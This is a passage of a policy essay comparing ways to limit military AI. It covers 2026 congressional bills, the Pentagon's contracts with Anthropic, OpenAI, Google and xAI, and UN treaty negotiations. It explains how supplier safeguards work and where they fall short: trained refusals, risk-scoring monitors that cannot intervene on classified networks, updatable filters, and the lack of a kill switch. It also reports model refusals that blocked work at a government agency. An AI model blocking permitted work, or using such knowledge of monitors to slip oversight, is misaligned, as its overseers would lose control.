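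A court might never decide any of this. The steel companies could sue Truman because he had taken their mills, but it's hard to think who could sue over an unlawfully autonomous drone. Individual members of Congress usually lack standing, and the people the drone attacks would mostly be foreigners abroad. A president can also sign a limit into law while reserving the right to set it aside, as George W. Bush did in 2005 with a ban on cruel treatment of detainees. Congress would therefore have to enforce most limits itself, through hearings and its control over funding and appointments.

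### What Congress had already enacted

Rozenshtein wrote that Congress had imposed some reporting duties and governance structures, but no substantive rules on which military uses of AI are allowed. That is a fair description of the law at the start of 2026. The defence department must notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 also requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons (section 1066), and the act for 2026 requires the department to notify the committees when it waives the directive's review.

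Congress went slightly further on nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the 2025 act declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use the weapons requires positive human action. This statement of policy carries some political weight but does not prohibit anything. An earlier bill, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, was stronger. It would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control, but the last recorded action on it is its referral to House committees.

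### The proposals of 2026

Members of Congress introduced at least seven bills on military AI between March and July 2026. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, began in March, by MeriTalk's dating, with the *AI Guardrails Act*, which consists almost entirely of three bans. Three other Democratic senators followed in June:

- Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*.
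- Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, the basis of his later amendment to the Senate's defence authorization bill.
- Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act.

In mid-July, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*.

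The annual defence authorization bills, S. 4784 in the Senate and H.R. 8800 in the House, also contain AI provisions. Liang traces the Senate's main provision to a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's armed services committee and its defence appropriations subcommittee, respectively. The provision also includes large parts of Kelly's bill, and the armed services committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the Senate proposals section by section and describes both authorization bills as they stood in early July.

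| Proposal | Bans | Approval | Exemptions and waivers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, AI Guardrails Act | AI launching or detonating nuclear weapons; domestic mass surveillance with AI; autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment | The secretary, for a waiver | The secretary may waive the weapons ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system errs no more often than a human operator | Proof of the error rate |
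| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | AI choosing nuclear targets or carrying out a launch; AI tracking, profiling or scoring of US persons in the country; most autonomous weapons, from development onwards | An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior, for "high-consequence" uses; Congress, for weapons outside the exemptions | Supervised local defence against equipment; interception of surface-to-air missiles; non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment; cyber defence, force protection and consent, for surveillance | Notice to Congress 15 days before a new category of use and 30 days before fielding an exempt weapon; Congress's approvals expire after three years |
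| Schiff, HALO Act, S. 4697 | AI removing humans from nuclear decisions; profiling people for exercising their rights; inferring traits such as religion; tracking people in the US without legal authority | The same senior officials as under Directive 3000.09, at the same two stages | Urgent missile defence that foreseeably kills or seriously injures nobody; cyber tools; mines; software that only identifies targets; no general waiver | Written attestation to Congress; the department must stop using systems that fail; whistleblower channels |
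| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs, H.R. 9729 | None outright; lethal use needs human oversight, approval or a human in the loop, and for five years a check of each target | No named office; the department identifies the responsible commander or operator | Missile defence and systems that intercept weapons used against the US or its forces | One report after a year |
| Kelly, S. 4682 | Fielding unsupervised autonomous weapons without certification | The director of operational test and evaluation | Design duties apply "to the maximum extent practicable"; interceptors with human supervision | Reports and classified briefings twice a year; an incident repository |
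| Senate authorization bill, S. 4784 | AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons; some domestic surveillance; autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment | The directive's reviews, written into law | No waiver of the three bans | Testing rules; an incident repository |
| House authorization bill, H.R. 8800 | None among its main AI provisions | Whatever a revised directive requires | Left to the department | An incident and vulnerability reporting programme |

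If the radar-hunting drone that needed senior review under the directive used AI to recognise its targets, the proposals would treat it differently. Schiff would send it to the same officials but give them more to verify. Kelly would require a certificate from the test office if nobody supervised the drone in flight. Under Gillibrand's bill, the Air Force couldn't develop it without going to Congress, and could field it only after both chambers had passed a joint resolution naming the system and its missions. Under Slotkin's bill and the Senate authorization bill, whether the drone was allowed would depend on the meaning of "appropriate" human judgment.

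The Senate bill is therefore milder than some of the coverage suggests. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described the bill's text as essentially banning lethal force applied "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive already imposes that standard, and the bill also makes it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The bill's main effect would be to stop Hegseth from dropping the standard by revising the directive, which would give it the kind of durability Rozenshtein wanted.

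Kelly's amendment is also weaker than its coverage suggests. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that it would effectively override Trump's June order to revise the directive, by blocking the removal of people from the "kill chain". But in Kelly's own bill, "ultimate human responsibility" includes the ability to supervise a weapon or stop it only "when appropriate given system design". An engineer who designs a weapon that nobody can supervise could argue that supervision isn't appropriate for that design. The certificate from the test office is a firmer safeguard, because the office that makes the decision doesn't buy the weapon.

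Slotkin's bill has a different tension, between the reason given for its bans and the terms for waiving one of them. Slotkin's office justifies the bans by arguing that some decisions must stay under human control whatever the merits of AI, because people must be accountable for lethal force. Yet the secretary may waive the ban on autonomous weapons if, among other conditions, the machine makes no more errors than a human operator. That condition concerns reliability, so meeting it gives people who object to autonomous killing on grounds of accountability no reason to change their minds.

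The bills treat AI targeting support differently. Gillibrand's bill would require a senior official's written approval for each use of software that fuses intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations. Schiff's bill exempts systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets. The House authorization bill would extend the directive to software that supports planning, target development or the choice of munitions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change." But the House would let the department write the rules for that software, while the Senate would put more of them in the statute.

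Small drafting choices could matter a great deal. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select *and* engage targets by itself, whereas the HALO Act's definition uses identify, select *or* engage. Read literally, the bill's definition covers a weapon that can only recognise a tank by itself. The bill also exempts autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" from several of its sections, including the one that contains all the surveillance bans. A government lawyer could argue that surveillance software qualifies for this exemption. Schiff's staff presumably didn't intend this, but courts and agencies work from the text.

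None of the Gillibrand, Schiff, Kelly or House bills sets a criminal penalty or lets an injured person sue. Officers could still face discipline for breaking regulations that the department issues under the law, but a secretary who failed to issue them would face nothing comparable. The toughest sanction is Schiff's rule that the department must immediately stop using non-compliant systems, but the same bill weakens it by allowing the department to justify "continued use" while it fixes the problem. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that in other areas of defence policy the Senate bill restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Congress could easily do the same to officials who miss an AI deadline.

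### One duty applied to three weapons

The House bill has an unusually concrete rule. For five years after enactment, commanders and operators using an autonomous or AI-enabled system would have to verify any target "using a secondary source or data" that did not come exclusively from AI.

The bill exempts missile defence, which covers a warship's gun when it shoots down incoming missiles. This exemption is necessary because a sailor with a few seconds to respond can't consult a second source. But part of the exemption applies to the system, whatever its target. Some of these guns can also fire at small boats, and if the gun counts as a "missile defense system", its crew could arguably skip the check when there are people in the boat.

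A drone hunting military vehicles might lose its radio link to jamming. If the operator chose a particular lorry before launch and checked it against a scout's report, the drone can still attack that lorry. If it finds a different lorry after the link fails, nobody can verify the new target, and the bill makes no exception for lost communications. The bill also doesn't define "target". On a strict reading, the drone must hold its fire, so an enemy could protect its vehicles by jamming, and jamming is a large part of why armies want autonomous drones. On a looser reading, the target is the whole class of lorries in a certain area, which the commander verified before launch, and the duty to verify hardly limits the drone.

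Schiff's bill would bar a drone that loses contact, as it might when jammed, from attacking anything an operator hasn't already selected. But the clause covers "general classes" of target as well as individual ones, so an operator who had selected a class in advance could perhaps let the drone continue. Kelly's bill calls for a way to take manual control of a jammed weapon, where practicable and appropriate. Manual control usually won't be practicable if the drone has lost its only radio link.

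The House bill's requirement looks easiest to meet for a planned air strike, which leaves hours or days for checking. Suppose Maven proposes a building as a command post, and an analyst checks a satellite photograph of it. A camera took the photograph, so AI didn't generate it and the analyst has arguably complied. But Maven may have used the same photograph, and a misleading image could then cause the same error in both the proposal and the check. Checking against a database that people compiled would also meet the requirement. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, blamed such a database for the American strike on the Iranian girls' school, which had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. If he is right, the check required by the bill could have confirmed the error.

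As drafted, the rule specifies where the second source must come from but not how good it must be. It would do more if it required a recent source, collected independently of whatever the software used. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) similarly objected that the answer to the bill's question "cannot be reduced to who clicks last".

The sponsors' other requirement is also looser than it sounds. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that the bill would ensure that humans make the final decision on lethal force. But the text calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so a person who only watches the system might be enough. The one report the bill requires must describe how far the new procedures prevented or delayed the use of force, but it need not count the mistakes they prevented. In a few years,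 Congress could therefore know a good deal about the rule's drawbacks but very little about its benefits.

### Where the legislation stands

The House passed its authorization bill on 22 July by 216 to 212. The Senate committee had approved its version by 18 to 9 in June, but a vote to begin floor debate failed on 14 July, 50 to 46, with 60 needed. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig dated 17 November, reported that the Senate hadn't taken up the bill since and that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Senate committee, told Defense Daily in November that he expected the bill and the year's defence spending to be settled at the same time. The stopgap law that funds the department runs out on 11 December. No final version of the authorization bill appears to have passed by early December.

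The bill and all the separate AI bills will expire unless Congress enacts them before 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and would then start again with their own drafts. That might not hurt the AI provisions much. Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate's main AI section, is in line to chair the Senate committee, and Adam Smith, his likely counterpart in the House, has promised more public testimony from senior officials. Trump could still veto the result, as he did with a defence authorization bill in December 2020. Congress overrode that veto, but an override takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

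### Objections to legislation

This year's authorization bill has been held up, which complicates the argument that a yearly act answers the charge of slowness. The AI provisions can pass only with the rest of the bill, which would authorize about $1.14 trillion. The Senate committee approved its AI language in June, but arguments over defence spending and the Iran war have since helped to delay the bill. Kelly voted against it even though it contained his amendment, objecting to its cost and to the way Trump had gone to war.

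Gillibrand's bill addresses slowness with a fast track for approving particular weapons. A resolution would leave committee automatically 20 days after introduction, and the Senate could debate it for no more than 10 hours. Congress could probably finish within two months of a request if it wanted to. But the bill sets no equivalent limit on debate in the House, where leaders who disliked a weapon could leave the resolution on the calendar.

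Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, favours legislative oversight of AI in targeting but worries about "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as the technology improves. Drafters can address this mainly by letting a rule expire, as the House bill's duty to verify targets would after five years, or by letting officials adjust it. The Senate authorization bill takes the second approach and has the department sort systems into two tiers of risk, each with its own level of required human judgment. But each adjustment returns some authority to the secretary, so a law flexible enough to satisfy Bender might disappoint Rozenshtein. Expiry dates seem the better compromise for rules about current technology, because Congress has to vote again to keep a rule. They make less sense for a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, because its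 supporters don't expect better software to change their minds.

Congress also lacks technical staff. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and although the Government Accountability Office has since built up a science and technology team, few members could judge a test plan for a drone swarm. They may not need to, because a statute can require a test, name an office to run it and hold the weapon back until the result is in, as Kelly's bill does. But according to Liang, the department's budget request would cut funding for the test office Kelly chose by two-thirds. Congress can refuse that cut, and giving the office new work would achieve little unless it does.

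Secrecy is a harder problem. The armed services committees can read classified material, and Gillibrand's bill would put the details of a proposed weapon in a classified annex. But the bill also requires a resolution "specifically naming the system and the authorized mission set", from which an adversary could learn what to prepare for. The bill's model wording avoids this by identifying the weapon only by the date of the secretary's request, but then the public wouldn't know what its representatives had approved. Kelly's bill handles secrecy more sensibly, with classified briefings on incidents and published standards for testing. Voters could at least read the standards, though they would have to trust the committees on whether a weapon met them.

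Even with those gaps, two committees with members from both parties would know more than they do now. Unlike the department's reviewers, they don't work for the secretary.

Supporters of legislation also cite public opinion, but polling so far shows more about which limits people want than about who they think should set them. In a 2026 poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, 75 per cent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment. Hegseth's officials could agree too, since they insist that a human already makes those decisions. To help settle who should set the limits, pollsters would have to ask people to choose among commanders, Congress, the companies and international agreement.

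## The case for limits set by the companies that build the models

Until Congress acts, a supplier's contract is the main way to hold the department to limits beyond existing law and its own policies. Anthropic's argument for such limits starts from a seller's ordinary freedom to decide what it sells, which leaves the department free to buy from somebody else. Amodei accepted the department's freedom to do so in February, when he called the choice of contractors its "prerogative" and offered to help it move to another provider. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, likewise treats the quarrel as a procurement disagreement. He mentions a group of companies that pledged not to weaponise general-purpose robots, and it would be hard to argue that this pledge gave them command of the army.

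That freedom shows that Anthropic may set limits, but not that it has chosen good ones. To defend its choices, Anthropic relies on its knowledge of its own product. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and not from second-guessing the department's operational expertise. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) explains that Claude picks its words by sampling from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question and state falsehoods with confidence. Anthropic has neither trained nor tested it for lethal autonomous warfare. Even a long record of summarising reports correctly would be little evidence of whether Claude could tell a lorry full of soldiers from one full of refugees.

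Anthropic's knowledge has gaps too. It can't monitor Claude on classified networks, so the department may come to know more than Anthropic about how well the model performs military tasks. The lack of testing is also a reason to test the model, but not quite a reason to forbid the untested uses. Amodei says the department did not accept his offer to work together on reliability.

Anthropic's remaining argument is that AI changes what is possible in surveilling Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address", as Amodei wrote to Michael. Congress may take years to update the law, whereas a contract takes effect as soon as both sides sign it. This is an argument for a stopgap, and it would lose much of its force once Congress had debated the question and voted, even if it voted for weaker limits than Anthropic wanted.

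### Anthropic's two limits and the reasons for them

The limit on fully autonomous weapons rests mainly on the claim that current models aren't reliable enough, and good enough test results ought to remove that objection. Amodei added that such weapons also need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist, so accuracy alone wouldn't be enough. But he doesn't object in principle to a machine that selects and attacks targets by itself.

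Amodei objects to mass domestic surveillance on principle. Anthropic also worries about errors, such as Claude collecting more information about Americans than its user intended. But a Claude that never made mistakes would make the surveillance more complete, and so more objectionable on Amodei's view.

Anthropic's expertise therefore supports one limit much better than the other. Its engineers know more than a general does about when Claude fails, but no more than any other citizen about how much surveillance a democracy should tolerate. To defend the surveillance limit, Anthropic has to rely on its freedom to refuse and on the gap in the law.

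These two limits remained from a longer list. Anthropic's general usage policy forbids customers to design weapons or to surveil people without their consent, among many other things. By January 2026 the version for the department already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and in the contract talks Anthropic agreed to give up most of the remaining restrictions. On 20 November Michael repeated to CNBC his May complaint that the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His complaint seems to describe the older terms better than Anthropic's last offer.

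### How a use limit works, and what survives on a classified network

Suppose an analyst asks the commercial version of Claude to build a profile of everyone who attended a protest in Ohio. The model may refuse, because Anthropic has trained it to decline some requests. Separate software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. The usage policy, which every customer accepts, also gives Anthropic grounds to end his access.

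Most of this disappears on Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. The model may still refuse, because the training is part of the model, but Anthropic made Claude Gov less prone to refuse than the commercial version. The monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. The contract still forbids the profile, but Anthropic would find out about it only if the department or a whistleblower disclosed it. The California court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

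Control of updates gives the supplier limited power over a deployed model. Once a Claude model is running on the department's systems, it does not change, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the department test before anyone uses it. Axios reported in April that Anthropic had told the federal appeals court in Washington it had no "kill switch". The government later dropped its claim that the company could manipulate a deployed model.

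The appeals court upheld one of the two designations in September anyway. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited past refusals. The refusals on record in the California case happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

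A trained refusal works even when no one outside the organization making the request knows about it, but it can also block a lawful request in the middle of an operation. A contract clause can't block requests itself, so it won't interrupt a mission or stop misuse that stays secret.

### What the other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI has published only the parts of its contract that concern limits. Google's terms are known only from an anonymous source quoted by the news site The Information, and xAI's are not public.

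| Supplier | Uses excluded | What this adds to existing law and policy | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its last offer) | Fully autonomous weapons; mass surveillance of Americans | A human role in lethal attacks, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't always require; a bar on some surveillance that may be lawful | The department day to day; Anthropic can object if it learns of a breach |
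| OpenAI | Independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control; deliberate surveillance of Americans | Little on weapons; on surveillance, a bar on using purchased personal data | The department, with OpenAI running its own filters and keeping cleared staff involved |
| Google (as reported) | Mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Probably little | The department; Google has no veto |
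| xAI | Nothing known | Nothing known | Presumably the department |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the agreement has more guardrails than any previous one for classified use, including Anthropic's. The wording on weapons doesn't support this claim. It bars the model from directing autonomous weapons by itself only where the law or the department's own policy "requires human control". The department's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop, so the clause forbids very little that the department hadn't already forbidden.

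OpenAI also says that its contract holds the department to today's laws and policies, even if they later change. That would be valuable while Hegseth is revising the directive. But the published text gives the directive's 2023 date only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control gives no date, so a government lawyer could read it as referring to whatever policy is in force at the time.

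OpenAI's better argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on an "edge device", meaning a computer aboard equipment such as a drone, whereas OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud. That restriction is a real obstacle for a drone that has to work through jamming, but less of one for a weapon with a dependable data link, which could in principle take its targets from a model in a distant data centre.

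OpenAI did get some limits on surveillance. The first version of its agreement barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities. An amendment on 2 March barred deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially, the example Amodei had used to show that the law was too weak. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for information about Americans that turns up in a search for something else.

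OpenAI also kept more technical power than Anthropic had. It says it retains "full discretion" over its safety software, including filters it can update while the department is using the model. The department thus accepted from OpenAI a kind of live control it had accused Anthropic of having. These terms are hard to reconcile with the June memorandum's ban on supplier interference, unless OpenAI cannot use its discretion to block the department's work.

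Google gave up that control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that the company agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the deal's wording is that Google's AI "shouldn't" be used for the excluded purposes without appropriate oversight. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's own AI laboratory DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Declining to build a product sets a firmer limit and is simpler, because the company doesn't have to police how anyone uses it. Google did this in February, when it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported.

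According to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, Musk's xAI appears to have signed without restrictions. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the department had agreed terms for its classified systems with xAI, Google and six other technology companies.

These contracts differ largely in who interprets them. Amodei said that during the ultimatum the department sent him wording that seemed to concede his two limits but included exceptions such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate", PPC Land reported. Such an exception would let the Pentagon set the limits aside whenever it chose. Even without one, the parties could disagree about what the limits mean. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to work out what counts as illegal surveillance of Americans.

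### Support from technical staff

Some employees of the rival suppliers wanted their companies to hold out as Anthropic had. On 27 April more than 560 Google employees published a letter urging their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse a classified military deal. Google amended its contract the same day. In 2018 a staff revolt had led Google to give up Project Maven, but this time it told employees that it "proudly" works with the military. Fortune (2026) notes that Google could point to competitors that had accepted similar terms, and to the legal and commercial risks of refusing them.

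Dozens of scientists and researchers at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic's California case in an amicus brief, a submission from people outside a lawsuit. They wrote in their personal capacities, and Protect Democracy filed the brief for them. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) quotes them as saying that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". Because they work for Anthropic's competitors, this is decent evidence that Anthropic's worry about reliability isn't just a pose.

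The brief gives less support to the idea that companies should set the rules. Its signatories insist on guardrails but acknowledge "various ways to establish" them, and a statute would be one.

### Objections from democracy, aircraft and the market

Hegseth's supporters object that no voter chose Anthropic. Scott Rutter, a retired Army officer, similarly complains in *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that a founder's conscience has become "the de facto rule-setter" for very consequential technology. He also thinks Anthropic forfeits its moral authority by selling systems that its chief executive expects to put many people out of work. That second complaint is about Anthropic's character, and the company could be wrong about jobs and still be right about autonomous weapons.

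Anthropic can answer the complaint about democracy by saying that its terms cover only Claude, so a refusal to sell isn't a command. This is convincing when the buyer has a choice. But early in 2026 Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, so for some months Anthropic's terms came close to being the Pentagon's rules. The sensible remedy was to bring in more suppliers, and Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has since called avoiding dependence on one vendor a priority.

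Rozenshtein's comparison with the F-35 is harder to answer. It holds that if Lockheed Martin may not choose the aircraft's missions, Anthropic should not choose Claude's. Castro's closest reply is that aerospace contractors routinely attach safety standards and "operational limitations" to what they sell. An aircraft's manual gives a maximum speed and load, for example, and nobody thinks this puts the manufacturer in command of military operations.

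That reply works fairly well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic is warning that its product can't do the job safely. The comparison is still imperfect, because a commander can knowingly exceed the manual's limits in an emergency and accept the risk, whereas Anthropic wanted a binding promise. The reply is much weaker for surveillance, because aircraft manuals don't prohibit missions on moral grounds. To defend its limit on surveillance, Anthropic has to argue that it is more like a company that declines to build a certain product than one that sells an aircraft and keeps a say in how it is used. But Anthropic had already sold Claude to the department, and Claude can do surveillance work without anyone building anything new.

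Rozenshtein also raised the objection that Anthropic's refusal achieved nothing, because the department could turn to OpenAI. But the amendment of 2 March covered the gap in the law that Amodei had publicised four days earlier. The timing doesn't prove that his refusal caused the amendment, but OpenAI's first version had left that gap open. A refusal can also be worthwhile to the person who refuses, even if somebody else then takes the job.

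The stronger the objection about democracy is, the weaker the objection about the market becomes. If every capable supplier adopted Anthropic's limits, the limits would work because the department couldn't buy elsewhere, but a handful of executives would then be setting military policy for the country. As long as the department can easily replace a supplier, that supplier's limits are legitimate but don't restrain the government much.

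### Starlink near Crimea

People who admire one company's limits may dislike another's. The best-known wartime example involves Musk's SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite internet service. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, guided through Starlink, towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their connection near the coast and washed ashore.

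Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea to stop the attack. Isaacson corrected this soon after an extract appeared. Coverage there was already off, the Ukrainians had wrongly thought it was on, and Musk refused their urgent request to extend it. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from offering service in Crimea without the government's approval. (Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage elsewhere, around Kherson, that same month. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.)

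Even in the corrected account, a private citizen decided whether an attack on an enemy fleet could go ahead. Musk feared nuclear escalation, so his motive was arguably as conscientious as Amodei's. Anyone who defends Anthropic and condemns Musk has to distinguish the two cases on grounds other than who was right.

The most promising test is about timing, under which a supplier's limits are acceptable if the buyer knows them before relying on the product and the supplier can't change them afterwards. Anthropic wrote down its excluded uses in advance, and it can't withdraw a deployed model in the middle of an operation. The Ukrainians didn't know where Starlink's coverage ended until they found out during an attack. OpenAI's cloud service looks more like Starlink than Anthropic's Claude Gov does, because OpenAI can update its filters at will.

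Anthropic itself may not have passed this test. In a court declaration, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 its leaders told him that the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to either limit. Anthropic presumably meant to be flexible, but an officer who telephones a supplier during an attack is in much the same position as the Ukrainians who asked Musk for coverage. A rule without exceptions would have given Anthropic less power. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government also gave the appeals court evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. This seems to conflict with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to particular operations. The California court, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had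 sought any say in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

### How narrow the limits are

In June a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the missile strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran. He said he didn't know, because Anthropic can't see how the military uses its models, but that this kind of use would not have broken the company's rules. Anthropic's principle is that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had followed it in this case (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*).

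Amodei's answer weakens Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations. US Central Command was using Maven, which included Claude, to help generate "points of interest" in a campaign that hit 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April. Anthropic's limits allowed all of this. When asked whether he was comfortable with Claude's role in killing people more quickly, Amodei said he supported a more effective military and that "you basically have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers".

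It also weakens the hope that a supplier's limits will protect civilians in war. Someone who approves a machine's suggestion after a few seconds satisfies Anthropic's rule just as fully as someone who spends a day checking it. Amodei could say only that he thought someone had followed the rule, because he had no way to find out.

Anthropic could extend its limits to targeting support, for example by requiring that each target be checked to a minimum standard. To enforce that, it would need to see how officers chose their targets and judge whether they had taken enough care. That would bring it much closer to the operational role that Hegseth accused it of wanting and that Amodei says belongs to the military.

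## The case for limits agreed between states

Governments and organisations that want an international treaty start from the fact that American directives, statutes and supply contracts do not limit the Russian or Chinese armed forces. If the United States alone gave up drones that hunt soldiers without supervision, its troops would still face such drones, and each one that appeared on a battlefield would be a reason to drop the limit. Under a treaty, each side gives up the weapon because its rivals do too. Hegseth's argument that military AI is a race is therefore a good objection to restraint by one country, but it could equally be a reason for the competing countries to agree on limits, if each could trust the others to keep them.

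Supporters also argue on behalf of the people these weapons would be used against. A family near a target in Iran can't vote for Congress, so American law protects it only as much as American voters and officials want it to. The family's government can at least take part in treaty talks. Many governments don't answer to their own people, so this is poor representation, but foreigners don't get even that much from commanders, Congress or the companies.

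The best-known advocates of limits agreed between states are the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict. In October 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president jointly called for new law on autonomous weapons. Guterres wanted states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", according to Stop Killer Robots (2023), a coalition of more than 300 organisations.

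Some of their reasons, unlike Amodei's worry about unreliable models, would still apply if the machines were more accurate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, finds it morally repugnant that a machine could decide to take a human life, as Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported.

### A ban on some weapons and rules for the rest

Most proposals for a treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose effects their users can't adequately foresee or control. An example would be a weapon that kept learning after launch and so changed what it attacked. The second is weapons designed or used to attack people directly. A tank is a military object wherever it stands, but whether someone may lawfully attack a person can change in seconds.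 A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected, and a farmer with a rifle may never have been a fighter.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC has since 2021 proposed limits of four kinds:

- They should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.
- Commanders should restrict the area, the duration and the scale of each use.
- Armies should use them only in situations such as those where no civilians are present.
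- People should be able to supervise them, and to step in and switch them off in time.

The radar-hunting drone that needs senior review under Directive 3000.09 would probably fall outside both bans, because it attacks equipment of a known type. But the Air Force would have to keep it away from civilians and stay in contact with it. The directive does not explicitly require either, and staying in contact would be hard against an enemy who jams radio links.

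The text that states are negotiating would require less. It comes from an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The group met twice in 2026, and on 5 September the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, announced that 128 states had reached consensus on a text (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

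American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation. They removed the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and a duty to take ethical considerations into account. They also removed a provision that people must review military targets identified by AI before an attack, which would have been the closest thing in the text to a rule on AI targeting support.

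Human Rights Watch listed further losses. The text no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, or explainability and traceability, which help investigators work out how a system reached a targeting decision and who was responsible. It also now refers to international humanitarian law, another name for the law of armed conflict, instead of international law in general. This leaves out human rights law, which would matter most if police or border guards used such weapons in peacetime.

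The text is currently a set of recommendations, and it keeps the two parts in outline. It still restricts systems that can't operate within the rules of armed conflict, which adds little because using such weapons is already unlawful. It also says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, which could add a good deal, depending on how much control the text requires.

### Consensus in Geneva and majorities in New York

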